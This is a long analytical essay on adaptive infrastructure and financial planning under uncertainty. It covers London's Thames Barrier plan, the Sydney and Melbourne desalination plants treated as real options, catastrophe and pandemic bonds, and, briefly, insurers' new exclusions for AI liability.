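In 1953 a North Sea storm surge caused a catastrophic flood. London's main response was the Thames Barrier at Woolwich, a row of ten steel gates that has operated since 1982. The Environment Agency runs the Barrier and leads the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. According to its review of the plan's first ten years, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Barrier and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes.

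Upstream of the Barrier, in central and west London, the walls only have to hold back ordinary high tides, because the agency closes the gates when it forecasts a tide that would overtop the walls. Downstream, the walls are higher because they have to hold back storm tides without the Barrier.

This arrangement can fail in two ways. A storm tide could be too high for the Barrier, which now protects central London against a tide with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. The agency could also have to close the gates too often. As the sea rises, more ordinary tides would overtop the upstream walls unless the gates were closed, and each closure takes time away from maintenance and delays ships. The agency has set the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. Raising the upstream walls lets higher tides through and so postpones when the Barrier reaches that limit.

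The number of closures is hard to use as a trigger because it varies so much from year to year. In the stormy winter of 2013–14, the agency closed the gates 50 times. It told the climate news site Carbon Brief that the figure in its strategy was an average over time, so one such year did not mean the Barrier had become unreliable. That was reasonable, since the Barrier had closed only about 221 times in total by summer 2026. But if closures rose steadily, a ten-year average would reach 50 about five years after the underlying level did, and the new walls would still have to be built. The agency therefore works from projections of future closures and uses the record to check them.

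The Environment Agency bases its deadlines on water levels. In its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the first stage of work raises some downstream defences by 30 to 60 centimetres and some upstream defences by about 50. A second stage adds another 100 to 150 centimetres downstream and, in some places, 50 upstream. If projections change, the agency moves the dates and keeps the heights. The main practical benefit of defining steps by conditions is that owners of river walls know what they will eventually have to build, even if the year changes.

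The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the state of the defences, Barrier closures, habitat and the number of people at risk. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan at least every ten years.

### What the ten-year review changed

The review found that the sea in the estuary had risen by about 1.4 millimetres a year on average between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. The agency also chose to plan for the highest rate of sea-level rise in the new national climate projections from 2018. It published the updated plan in April 2023. The table combines the dates in the two versions, which the agency lists in its ten-year review, its guidance on the Barrier and *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

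| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 | None |
| Choose the Barrier's successor or upgrade | 2050 | 2040 | 10 years earlier |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 | 15 years earlier |
| Have the chosen option working, and raise downstream defences again | 2070 | 2070 | None |
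| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 | 10 years earlier |

The 15-year change came from a better model of closures. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes how the agency and the University of Southampton built it in 2021 and 2022. The model uses Monte Carlo simulation of many possible futures to estimate the lowest, highest and average number of closures to expect. It accounts for storm surges, river flow, errors in tide forecasts and the cycles that make high tides higher in some years than in others. These cycles and the new climate data both contributed to the earlier date. Planners using a smooth average would have missed the years in which a tidal peak pushes closures over the limit.

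The agency moved the decision on the Barrier for a different reason. It still expects the present Barrier to give enough protection until 2070, but now allows more time for planning and approval before construction. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream works from 5 years to between 10 and 15, so planning for defences due in 2040 has to start between 2025 and 2030. The agency, the councils and the owners of the defences have until 2030 to produce a plan for raising them. That deadline leaves no slack if planning the works takes 10 years, and the defences will be late if it takes 15.

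The review also widened the choice of what to build. The agency had favoured either upgrading the existing Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. After updating the costs and benefits, it found two more options nearly level with these, a new barrier at Gravesend Reach and an upgrade combined with four areas of marsh that would store flood water. The storage option needs more reliable flood forecasts than the agency has now. All seven options on the agency's list remain open, but it can't justify the cost of the other three at present. Those three have a second set of gates and locks for ships, and the agency still expects to need that kind of barrier by 2120, whichever option it picks first.

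At least one revision improved the outlook, when the agency cut its estimate of the intertidal habitat the estuary would lose by 2105 from 1,200 hectares to 598. But so far no deadline for a flood defence has moved later.

### When the Barrier itself wears out

The plan assumes that the existing Thames Barrier will last until 2070. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior Environment Agency officials thought it might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to Rosanes's summary of the report, *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, the officials blamed wear from more frequent closures. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion, up from public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion, and could take 30 years to build.

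If those figures are right, a decision in 2040 would be too late. The work takes thirty years, so the barrier would be ready in 2070, just in time for the official plan. To have one working by 2060, the government would need to decide by 2030, and to have one by 2050 it would have needed to decide by 2020.

The evidence for the earlier dates is thin, however. The newspaper also reported that closures would reach 50 a year by 2035. The Barrier was approaching its 200th closure at the start of 2021 and had passed 221 by August 2026, a rate of only four or five a year. Reaching 50 by 2035 would take a tenfold rise in nine years. The figure of 50 could be a cautious estimate or describe a peak year, but it is hard to believe as a forecast of the average. In the agency's on-the-record response, Caroline Douglass, its executive director for flood risk, said only that it was assessing options that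 included upgrading or replacing the Barrier (Greenwich Wire, 2026).

Even so, the report points to a weakness in the plan. The agency based its deadlines on sea level, but worn machinery can also end a barrier's life. A pathway needs a separate tipping point and trigger for each way a measure can fail. The plan includes some steps to reduce wear. By 2030, according to the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*, the agency aims to improve its tide forecasts so that it makes fewer precautionary closures. From 2035 it will stop closing the gates for smaller river floods, and before then it has to find other ways to protect the west London communities that rely on those closures.

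Flood Re and the Thames Barrier both hedge against flooding, but Rosanes also points out that Flood Re, the British scheme that keeps flood insurance affordable for households at high risk, is due to end in 2039, before the barrier can be renewed. Insurers would then charge according to the risk while London still depended on an ageing barrier.

### Land, money and owners

To keep seven options open, the agency has to protect the sites for all of them and have the right to that land until it chooses. It has marked out 4 square kilometres around Long Reach and 7 around Gravesend Reach as areas of interest. Demand for land in the estuary is very high. The agency plans to allow suitable temporary uses of the sites, so that less is lost by waiting. It has until 2030 to produce a land plan.

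The larger gap is in the funding. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the expected cost from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, including a replacement for the Barrier. That is about 50% more than the 2012 estimate because of inflation, defences that deteriorated faster than expected and a better understanding of the work needed. The £20 billion now reported for the new barrier alone would exceed that total. Government grants won't cover the work, and they require contributions from those who benefit. The agency promised an investment strategy by 2025, including a way to pay for the new barrier, but in August 2026 it was still exploring how to fund the upgrades.

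People and firms that own land beside a river wall are generally responsible for the wall, although under an 1879 act covering part of London the agency can do the work itself and recover the cost. Meeting the 2050 deadline for raising the upstream walls therefore depends on many private owners, and Rosanes reports doubts inside the agency about whether this is feasible. Raising these walls is also meant to reduce the strain on the Barrier, so a delay would bring forward the Barrier's much larger bill.

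New Zealand had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Judy Lawrence, a climate adaptation researcher in Wellington, worked with Haasnoot to introduce adaptive pathways to the regional council that manages the Hutt River, partly through a game in which players manage a river system through decades of uncertain climate. In 2017 the Ministry for the Environment recommended the method to councils in its national guidance on coastal hazards. The guidance had no legal force, and councils received no dedicated money to carry out the plans.

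Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of the North Island, was one of the first places to try the method along a stretch of coast. Two city and district councils, the regional council and Māori groups worked on a strategy for the shore between Clifton and Tangoio up to 2120. In 2018, panels of local people recommended a pathway for each vulnerable section, with a short-term, a medium-term and a long-term step. Typical early steps were adding shingle to the beach or building groynes, which are low walls that trap it. On some sections, the last step was to move homes away from the shore.

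The councils then disagreed about which of them should do the work and collect the money. Beachfront owners gain most from a protected beach, but most ratepayers live inland. The councils discussed having residents pay into a fund in advance, to spread the cost among people who benefit at different times. By 2021 they had still not agreed who was responsible, and they asked Raynor Asher, a retired judge, to review the question. Asher recommended that the regional council take charge of the coastal works and the rates to fund them. His recommendation came three years after the panels had agreed on what to build, and it settled only which council would be responsible.

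In February 2023 Cyclone Gabrielle devastated parts of Hawke's Bay, mostly through river flooding, for which the coastal strategy had no trigger. An adaptive pathway covers only the hazards its planners chose to map, and this limit applies to the Thames as well.

### Revisions, works and losses

There is good evidence that planners revise pathways when conditions change. The Environment Agency measured a faster rise in sea level, built a better model of closures and brought the deadline for expensive work forward by 15 years. It acted while the Thames Barrier was working well and without waiting for a flood, which is unusual in flood policy. The next monitoring review was due in 2025, and a public summary followed in August 2026. The 2007 Colorado River rules, in contrast, needed three rounds of emergency measures.

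The evidence that costly steps follow is much weaker. The Environment Agency has completed the first ten years of work under the plan, according to its *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme*. The work better protected more than 34,000 homes, and the agency counts £110 million in capital savings. But it repaired and improved the existing system, which any sensible plan would have included. No one has yet had to switch to a new pathway on the Thames map. The first hard deadline is 2040, and the steps worth monitoring are those that should make it possible to meet, such as the funding strategy and the land plan.

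Nobody can yet show that the plan has lowered flood losses. London has not had a major tidal flood since 2012, but this is almost no evidence of the plan's effect, because the Barrier was already there and the chance of even one storm tide beyond its 1-in-1,000 standard in 14 years is about 1.4%. The plan's contribution will show up much later, if the walls are high enough in the 2050s and would not have been under the old dates. Even then, the outcome can only be compared with a model of what would have happened without the plan.

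Analysts could run an earlier test by comparing the agency's spending with the cost of a fixed plan across many simulated rates of sea-level rise, much as the Bureau of Reclamation compared plans for the Colorado River. This would show whether the flexibility is worth what the agency pays for land, monitoring and repeated studies, but not whether the agency will act in time.

### Where a pathway hedges and where it gains

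The pathway is a hedge that limits the damage if the sea rises faster than expected. London would build sooner and avoid some years of poor protection, but it would still pay more, and earlier, than if the forecast had held.

If the sea rises slowly, the agency can delay the works. According to its ten-year review, deadlines can move later as well as earlier. The gain from delaying the £20 billion barrier can be roughly estimated by discounting future spending at 3% a year, so that £1.03 next year counts the same as £1 today. Valued at the planned date, building ten years later costs the equivalent of £14.9 billion, a saving of £5.1 billion, while building ten years earlier costs £26.9 billion, or £6.9 billion more.

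If both surprises are equally likely, their average is £20.9 billion, slightly worse than the £20 billion in the forecast case, so the right to move the date fails the average test even before counting flood damage. It passes only if more than about 57% of surprises are slow. They may well be that common, because the agency plans with the highest official rate of sea-level rise. This is a benefit of choosing a pessimistic forecast and being ready to relax it.

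The result changes if slow sea-level rise also lets London build something cheaper. If upgrading the existing gates were then enough and cost the equivalent of £10 billion, the average cost of the two surprises would fall to £18.4 billion and the portfolio would gain. It breaks even if the slow case costs about £13.1 billion, just below the cost of simply waiting. Most of the potential gain therefore comes from the right to choose a smaller project or none, not from the right to wait. This is why keeping four options nearly level has some value, as long as the agency doesn't commit to the most expensive one before it has to. The next section gives prices for this kind of right from two desalination cases.

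Even if the sea rises slowly, the agency might not postpone work. The 2023 guidance on the Barrier mentions only the possibility of earlier deadlines. Postponing a flood defence exposes an official to a visible risk for a saving that few people notice, and building early rarely draws criticism. To benefit from slower sea-level rise, the agency would need a trigger for postponing work as definite as the ones for speeding it up, such as a rate of rise below which the decision automatically moves back by five years.

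## Desalination plants in Sydney and Melbourne

A long drought in the 2000s led Australian governments to spend about A$10.2 billion on six desalination plants. In 2006 Sydney's government prepared for a plant without committing to build it, which gave it a real option. It decided to build a year later, as the drought was easing. Melbourne's government ordered a larger plant without that preparation. Both plants stood idle for years after completion and later supplied water in dry spells, so their cost can be compared with what they provided.

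### Why waiting can be worth paying for

A real option has value only if the step it covers is hard to undo. The owners of a desalination plant cannot get their money back if the rain returns. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined the same problem for wild land that nobody could restore after development. They showed that leaving the land alone has an extra value when people may later learn how much it is worth, because they can still choose whether to develop it. Claude Henry published a paper the same year on what he called the irreversibility effect. The OECD uses the term quasi-option value, which it defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has no such value if it brings no new information.

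In 1994 the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck published a book that applied similar reasoning to business investment, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, took up the question of how the two ideas relate. In both, the person holding the option acts only if acting pays:

payoff = max(V − K, 0)

Here V is the value of acting and K is its cost. Suppose a plant costs 100, and next year its owners will learn whether it is worth 170 or 50, with equal chances. Its average value is 110, so building today gains 10 on average and would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Owners who wait will build only in the good case, so they gain either 70 or nothing, an average of 35. If the delay costs them 8 in lost output whenever they do build, they still average 31.

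Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two measures of this advantage. The quasi-option value is what learning is worth to somebody who has already decided to wait. In the example it is 29, because owners who waited a year and learned nothing would average only 2. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the net gain from waiting compared with building now, which is 21. The decision should rest on the second figure, since it includes the cost of delay.

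An option is worth more when uncertainty is greater, because its payoff is convex. If the plant could be worth 200 or 20, its average value would still be 110 and building today would still gain 10, but the option would now pay 100 or nothing, an average of 50 instead of 35. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some results of this kind change when planners can choose how much to build as well as whether to build. Water agencies usually can, since they can start with a small plant and expand it later.

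### Building, preparing or waiting

The numbers in this example are invented. A city can build a desalination plant now for 1,000, or it can spend 50 to choose a site, get the approvals and finish the design. If it only prepares and drought comes, construction and a brief shortage cost another 1,200. If it does nothing and drought comes, emergency measures and a long shortage cost 3,500.

| Plan | Cost without drought | Cost with drought | Expected cost at a 30% chance of drought |
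|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prepare, then build if drought comes | 50 | 1,250 | 410 |
| Wait unprepared | 0 | 3,500 | 1,050 |

A planner who compared only building and waiting would build, by a narrow margin. Preparing costs less than half as much as either, and would still be better than building now if the preparation cost up to 640 instead of 50. Preparing beats waiting if the chance of drought is above about 2%, and beats building now if it is below about 79%.

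Preparing can fail, however, if the reservoirs empty before the plant is finished. If running out of water cost a city 10,000, preparing would cost as much on average as building now once about 22% of droughts emptied the reservoirs that fast, even at a 30% chance of drought. If running out cost only 3,500, the share would have to be about 86%. So the case for preparing also depends on how quickly storages can fall and how bad it would be to run dry, which the table leaves out.

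### Sydney's option

Sydney's dams hold about five times the water the city uses in a year. The New South Wales government first listed desalination as a possible source in 2004, and in 2005 it planned to build a plant whether or not the drought continued. It then commissioned a review from the Institute for Sustainable Futures, a research group at the University of Technology, Sydney, and the consultancy ACIL Tasman. The institute's record of its *Review of the Metropolitan Water Plan* (2007) describes an alternative in which rainfall and measures to reduce demand could meet the city's needs in 2015, and the ability to bring in groundwater and desalination quickly would protect it against a severe drought.

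The reviewers advised the government to prepare a plant and start construction only if the dams fell below about 30% full. They estimated that this would save an average of A$1.1 billion compared with committing to build at 48%, roughly their level at the time. The average reflects a small chance that the dams would reach the trigger within a few years, when the saving would be minor, and a much larger chance that they would not reach it for decades.

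The government adopted the trigger in February 2006. The budget that June set aside A$43.1 million for preparation, about 2% of what the plant eventually cost, but some people still thought this wasteful. The same month, Cohen, as chair of a parliamentary inquiry, called on the government to drop the plan and recycle wastewater instead (Cohen, 2011, *We have the water, but do we have the will?*).

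Sydney's dam levels kept falling. In February 2007, a month before a state election, the dams were 34.3% full and Premier Morris Iemma promised to build the plant. The opposition promised a wastewater recycling plant and presented the vote as a choice between the two. Iemma's party won, and rain raised the dam levels. According to the Productivity Commission's *Australia's Urban Water Sector* (2011), an inquiry by the Australian government's independent economic adviser, the dams were 38.4% full on election day in March. They were 51.4% full in late June, when the government named its preferred builder and doubled the planned capacity to 250 million litres a day. On 18 July, with the dams at 57.2%, the state's water company, Sydney Water, signed the contracts.

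### Was the trigger too low?

Sydney Water's *Australia’s urban water sector* (2011), its reply to the inquiry's draft report, defends the decision. The plan had assumed the plant would be ready before the dams fell to 15%. In 2006 they were dropping by about two percentage points a month, and construction would take three years. An independent panel of water experts had also urged the government to start a little before the trigger, because so many countries were building desalination plants that suppliers might cause delays.

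The trigger calculation used for the Thames also works here, with the signs reversed because the danger is a falling level:

trigger level = lowest safe level + (rate of fall × lead time)

Dam levels fell from 44.6% in February 2006 to 34.3% a year later, or about 0.9 points a month. Construction took 30 months from contract signing to the first water in January 2010. If the lowest safe level was 15%, the trigger should have been about 41%. A trigger of 30% would have worked only if the fall had slowed to half a point a month, perhaps through groundwater use and tighter water restrictions. The panel's advice was sound, and the promise made at 34.3% was, if anything, late.

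By the same calculation, the July contract is hard to defend. At the previous year's rate, the dams would have taken about 49 months to fall from 57.2% to 15%, so the government could have waited another year and a half and still finished the plant in time. At Sydney Water's rate of two percentage points a month, the dams would have taken only 21 months. But a city with five years of storage loses water that fast only when almost nothing flows into its dams, and no plan that started in 2007 could have covered that case for long.

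The government instead justified going ahead by saying that it had made a firm commitment to build when it requested tenders, to give bidders certainty. The Productivity Commission objects that this treated the whole cost as already spent before any work had begun. Compensating bidders for a cancellation would probably have cost little compared with the value of being able to cancel.

Giurco, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Desalination for Urban Water*, suggest another way to keep the option of building open. The government could have commissioned the design first and tendered construction and operation separately. Having the design ready would have shortened the lead time, so the government could have waited to see the winter rain before deciding whether to build. All four authors worked at the institute that carried out the 2006 review, and one of them, Stuart White, co-wrote it. They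 are defending their own side's advice, but the dam levels support their argument.

### What Sydney's plant has done since

Sydney's plant cost A$1.89 billion and can supply 90 billion litres a year, equal to 18% of the city's consumption in 2009–10. It ran for a two-year proving period, and the operator shut it down in 2012 as the dams filled. Turner et al. (2017) still described it as unused. The operator restarted it in early 2019, after drought had lowered the dams below 60% of capacity. The dams fell to about 42% before heavy rain in February 2020.

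A full year of output adds less than four percentage points to Sydney's storage, so even without the plant the dams would probably have stayed above the original 30% trigger, but they would have fallen to the more cautious 41%. A government that had kept its option to build and used the 41% trigger might therefore have started construction around 2020 instead of 2007. Delaying the A$1.89 billion of spending by 13 years would have saved about A$0.6 billion at the 3% discount rate used above for the Thames Barrier, and A$1.1 billion at 7%, the rate the state used for many years. Neither figure includes the cost of maintaining an idle plant, the cost of renewing the approvals and designs in the meantime, or the value of the water the plant supplied in 2019 and 2020.

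The 2017–2020 drought also changed how the state uses triggers. The dams emptied faster than planners had expected from earlier droughts, which left less time to build. According to WaterNSW's *Greater Sydney Drought Response Plan* (2026), dam levels used to guide the timing of drought measures, but planners now need more sophisticated analysis of the risk. This change is sensible because a fixed level doesn't account for how fast the dams are emptying, but it also gives officials more room for judgment, which was the weak point in 2007.

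### Melbourne's contract

Melbourne's drought was more alarming. Ben-David (2013), chair of the state's economic regulator, describes it in *Paying for the Victorian desalination plant*. The reservoirs were a little under 60% full in January 2006. They usually refilled in spring, but that year they did not, and by May 2007 they were about 30% full. The newspaper *The Age* ran a clock counting down the days until the city ran out of water. Many people thought the drought was a permanent change in the climate.

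The Victorian government announced a desalination plant on 19 June 2007. According to *The Victorian Desalination Project*, a history by AquaSure, the private consortium that built the plant, the government called for expressions of interest a year later and awarded the contract on 30 July 2009. Melbourne's reservoirs had been about 26% full in June 2009. Rain returned in mid-2010, less than a year after construction began, and the reservoirs had peaked at just over 80% by the time AquaSure finished the plant in December 2012.

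| | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|
| Government announces it will build | February 2007, dams 34.3% full | June 2007, about 30% |
| Contract signed | July 2007, 57.2% | July 2009, about 26% |
| Capacity (billion litres a year) | 90 | 150 |
| Share of 2009–10 consumption | 18% | 43% |
| Construction cost | A$1.89 billion | A$3.5 billion |
| Plant ready | January 2010, 52.7% | December 2012, just over 80% |

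Sydney had water from its plant 35 months after the premier's promise, while Melbourne's took five and a half years. Preparation explains only part of the difference, because Melbourne's plant is larger and the government was looking for private finance during the global financial crisis. But a city that fears running out of water has good reason to pay to get a plant two and a half years sooner. If the drought had continued, Melbourne would have had to manage without the plant until the end of 2012.

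It is harder to argue that Melbourne committed too early. The government signed the contract when the reservoirs were close to their lowest point, after two more poor years, and could not have known that rain was a year away. The stronger criticism is that it bought a single very large plant on terms that left it few choices later.

The Victorian Department of Treasury and Finance's *Victorian Desalination Project* puts the whole contract, including finance and operation, at A$5.72 billion in 2009 money. The state pays AquaSure a yearly security payment for keeping the plant available, whether or not it orders water. Ben-David puts this payment at about A$650 million at first, rising to A$800 million by the end of the 27-year schedule. Each year the minister chooses how much water to order, from nothing to 150 billion litres, and the state pays for the amount delivered. By Ben-David's figures,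 a full order added only about A$105 million to the first year's bill. The state therefore has a yearly option on the plant's output, but ordering less water avoids only a small part of the cost.

The minister announced the first order, for 50 billion litres, in March 2016, and water began to flow a year later. According to the contract's payment schedule, customers had by then paid more than A$2.5 billion in security payments. Most of this repaid the cost of construction, which an unused option to build would have avoided. Present customers also pay more than their share, because the payments run for 27 years, while Melbourne Water, the state-owned wholesaler that passes them on, expects the plant to last 50.

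### What early investment cost

The Productivity Commission modelled water supply in Melbourne and Perth and estimated that building desalination plants too early, too large or ahead of cheaper sources would cost the two cities between A$3.2 billion and A$4.2 billion over 20 years, in present value. Melbourne accounts for most of this, about A$3.5 billion in the central case, but part of its cost comes from the Sugarloaf pipeline, which brings river water to the city from the north.

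The estimate does not rely on hindsight, because the model assigns probabilities to many sequences of wet and dry years. It compares the average result when the government must start the projects in the first year with the average result when it builds whatever is cheapest as the years unfold. Assuming a drier climate makes Melbourne's 20-year loss smaller, but it is still A$2.7 billion. The plants stand unused in many of the rainfall sequences, and even when they run they rarely earn enough to recover their cost.

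Several of the model's assumptions favour waiting, however. It assumes that water prices rise in dry years and people use less, whereas Australian regulators usually set prices for three to five years at a time. Without flexible prices, cities restrict water use, for example by banning sprinklers. The Commission estimated separately that restrictions would cost Melbourne about A$0.7 billion over ten years in the central case and A$1.5 billion in a drier climate. The ten-year losses from the two building projects are A$2.0 billion and A$1.5 billion. If the alternative to building was restrictions, the projects were a poor choice under the central assumptions and roughly break-even in a drier climate.

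The model also lets the city buy water from irrigators, which costs much less than desalination, and resell it if it rains. But this source depends on the same rain as the reservoirs. In the Commission's study of Adelaide, holders of the most reliable irrigation rights in Victoria received an average of 87% of their entitlement over a ten-year dry period, and only 35% in 2008–09. The Commission thought that cities could manage these shortfalls fairly cheaply by storing water and buying extra rights. That is plausible in a moderate drought but less so in one worse than any on record, which is what the plants insure against.

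The Commission also estimated the value of flexibility. It compared a single investment plan that had to handle every rainfall sequence with a set of plans that could change as the rain became known. Melbourne's supply cost A$2.8 billion over ten years under the single plan and A$1.9 billion under the flexible ones, a saving of A$0.9 billion. With low inflows, the saving doubled to A$1.8 billion, because the single plan required even more construction for a worst case that seldom occurred. Melbourne Water's submission to the inquiry, *Australia’s Urban Water Sector*, agrees that the real options method has "considerable appeal", but expresses reservations.

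All these figures depend on probabilities for future rainfall, which planners lack under deep uncertainty, so the sensitivity tests are more useful than the central estimates. Flexibility saved money in every climate the Commission tested, but those climates did not include the permanent drying that many people in Melbourne feared in 2007.

### Melbourne's plant in dry years

Ministers in Victoria have defended the plant as a way to keep reservoirs from falling to critical levels, rather than something to switch on once they have. The evidence from later dry years is mixed. In March 2019 the reservoirs were below 55%, and the Premier of Victoria (2019) said they would have been almost down to 50% without desalinated water. The minister then ordered 125 billion litres a year for the next three years. SBS's *Desal tops up Melbourne water storages* reports that the reservoirs were 49.8% full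 when that water began to arrive.

In April 2026, after the steepest yearly fall in reservoir levels since the drought of the 2000s, the government ordered the full 150 billion litres for the first time (Parker, 2026, *Melbourne orders 150GL of water from Victorian desalination plant*). The plant started delivering on 1 June, a month early, when the reservoirs were below 64% full. Water from Melbourne's system had kept Geelong, a nearby city, from severe restrictions. By 1 September, after fairly good winter rain, Melbourne's reservoirs were back up to 69.3% (Eco News, 2026, *Melbourne's Annual Water Outlook*).

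Before the 2026 order, Melbourne's plant had delivered 505 billion litres in ten years, about a third of what it could have produced. Three-quarters of that water came in the three years from 2019. Without the plant, the city's reservoirs would have fallen to about 45% in 2019, so they would not have reached a 30% trigger at any time since it opened, although they might have reached a more cautious one. The plant has probably spared the city some water restrictions. Since it opened, Melbourne has not had the kind of drought the government bought it for, so its value as insurance remains untested.

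Once a desalination plant is finished, its construction cost is already paid or owed and running it is comparatively cheap, so its owners face a different choice from a government deciding whether to build. *Why we need to use water desalination plants early*, published in Sustainability Matters, argues for running the plants before reservoirs get low, to build up a buffer and avoid an emergency expansion. This is good advice for Melbourne now, but it doesn't show that building in 2009 was right.

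### Exercising an option under pressure

A government that holds an option can exercise it too early as well as too late, and politics favours acting early, as it does with flood defences on the Thames. Premier Iemma also had to plan around the election campaign, when Australian governments avoid major decisions. Giurco and colleagues report concern that the dams would fall to 30% during those weeks. Promising the plant beforehand solved that problem, but it turned the option to build into an obligation to voters.

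Early in 2007 the government was planning for continued drought, but the forecast broke in the city's favour and dam levels rose 23 points in five months. In the invented example, a prepared city that expects drought and gets rain spends 50 instead of 1,250, while a city that has already built saves nothing. Sydney could have made the same kind of saving by letting the tender lapse, but the government signed a contract for twice the capacity it had first planned.

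A better rule would have included a check just before signing. The reviewers had given Sydney a cheap, well-designed option, and the 2006 plan set a dam level at which to start. But the government did not revisit the decision when the drought broke, and it used the option with the dams 27 percentage points above the trigger. If the tender had let the state withdraw for a fixed fee once the dams passed 50%, bidders would have known the terms in advance and the premier could have cancelled without breaking a promise.

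## Catastrophe bonds and other contracts that pay after disaster

A contract that pays out after a disaster brings in money from outside, unlike a flood barrier or a desalination plant, so it is an obvious candidate for a measure that leaves its holder better off after a shock. Governments have bought such contracts against hurricanes and epidemics, and some researchers want AI developers to buy them too.

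### How a catastrophe bond works

Suppose a government wants insurance against a hurricane. Investors put up $150 million, and a trustee keeps it in safe assets for a few years while the government pays the investors a yearly premium. If no qualifying storm comes, the investors get their money back. If one does, the government gets some or all of it. Because the cash is already there, the government doesn't have to worry that its insurer will go bankrupt. The World Bank issues Jamaica's bonds and passes the cover on to the country.

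Governments usually choose a parametric trigger, which bases the payout on a physical measurement such as the air pressure at the storm's centre (lower in stronger storms). Nobody has to assess the damage first, so the money can arrive within weeks. A government also can't raise its payout by neglecting its buildings. The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the payout won't match the loss. A government may receive nothing when a moderate storm floods a city, or a full payout when a strong one crosses empty land.

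The premium is typically several times the average yearly loss that investors expect, so a country that bought this protection for decades would probably pay in more than it got back. Buying it can still be sensible, because a dollar is worth more to the country in the weeks after a hurricane, when tax revenue has collapsed and lenders are nervous.

### Jamaica's two hurricanes

Jamaica's 2024 bond covered $150 million. Its payout depended on a storm's central pressure and on how many of 19 areas around the island the storm crossed. The smallest possible payout was 30% of that, or $45 million.

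Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl passed just south of the island in July 2024, although the government declared the whole island a disaster area. According to Insurance Journal (2024), Beryl crossed six of the bond's 19 areas, but its pressure was not low enough in any of them to trigger a payment. Artemis, a news site that covers the catastrophe bond market, reported a pressure of 959 millibars, and rising, when the storm was closest. Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, puts the damage and losses at 1.1% of GDP, or a little over $200 million, and finds that the bond narrowly missed paying its $45 million minimum, which would have covered about a fifth of the loss.

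Campaigners were angry, and Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) describes investors earning double-digit returns while the cost to issuers soared. In its *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments*, Jamaica's finance ministry replied that the bond was meant for a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane making landfall, and that Beryl would certainly have triggered it if it had come ashore. This is a fair defence of the design, because Jamaica had other funds for smaller storms, several of which did pay, and a looser trigger would have cost more every year. The Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica’s World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) also acknowledges this trade-off. The jump in payout from nothing to $45 million is harder to defend, since a storm with slightly lower central pressure would have done much the same damage.

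Hurricane Melissa, the most powerful storm to hit Jamaica, came ashore in October 2025. On 7 November the World Bank (2025) announced that Jamaica's catastrophe bond would pay out in full, $150 million, and the money had arrived by December (You, *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*). A regional insurance pool paid nearly $92 million more, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025). The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, about 41% of GDP. The bond therefore covered 1.7% of the damage, and the bond and pool together covered 2.7%.

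Basis risk caused the shortfall after Beryl, whereas after Melissa the trigger worked but the contract was too small to cover the damage. The bond that replaced it in May 2026 provides $200 million over four hurricane seasons (World Bank, *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica*, 2026), which would have covered 2.3% of Melissa's damage.

The bond is a small hedge. Even the full payout fails the break test, because Jamaica would have needed nearly 60 times as much just to cover the physical damage. The bond also pays Jamaica nothing in an unusually calm year.

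### The pandemic bonds

In June 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to fund the response to disease outbreaks in poor countries and added $105 million of similar cover through derivatives. Payouts depended on the number of deaths, the spread to other countries, the growth in cases and a waiting period of 12 weeks.

The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed nearly 2,300 people, but the bonds paid nothing because the terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. COVID-19 met the conditions, which the calculation agent confirmed on 17 April 2020, 11 weeks after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The payout was $195.8 million, of which $132.5 million came from the bonds. The World Bank divided the money among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. It later dropped its plans for a second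 bond issue.

An early payment might have helped contain an outbreak, but these triggers allowed payment only once the outbreak was undeniable. Their designers had good reason to be cautious, because a looser trigger would have led to payouts for many outbreaks that died out, and investors would have charged more to cover them.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Most AI insurance is ordinary liability insurance, which pays when a court finds the policyholder responsible for harm or the parties settle. Many older policies cover AI losses only because they never mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies, where nobody has priced it. Trout, the lead author, works for a company that sells AI cover.

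Insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, reports that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. A standard exclusion for general liability policies took effect on 1 January. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a firm could lose its cover because a plaintiff alleged that it used AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions mean.

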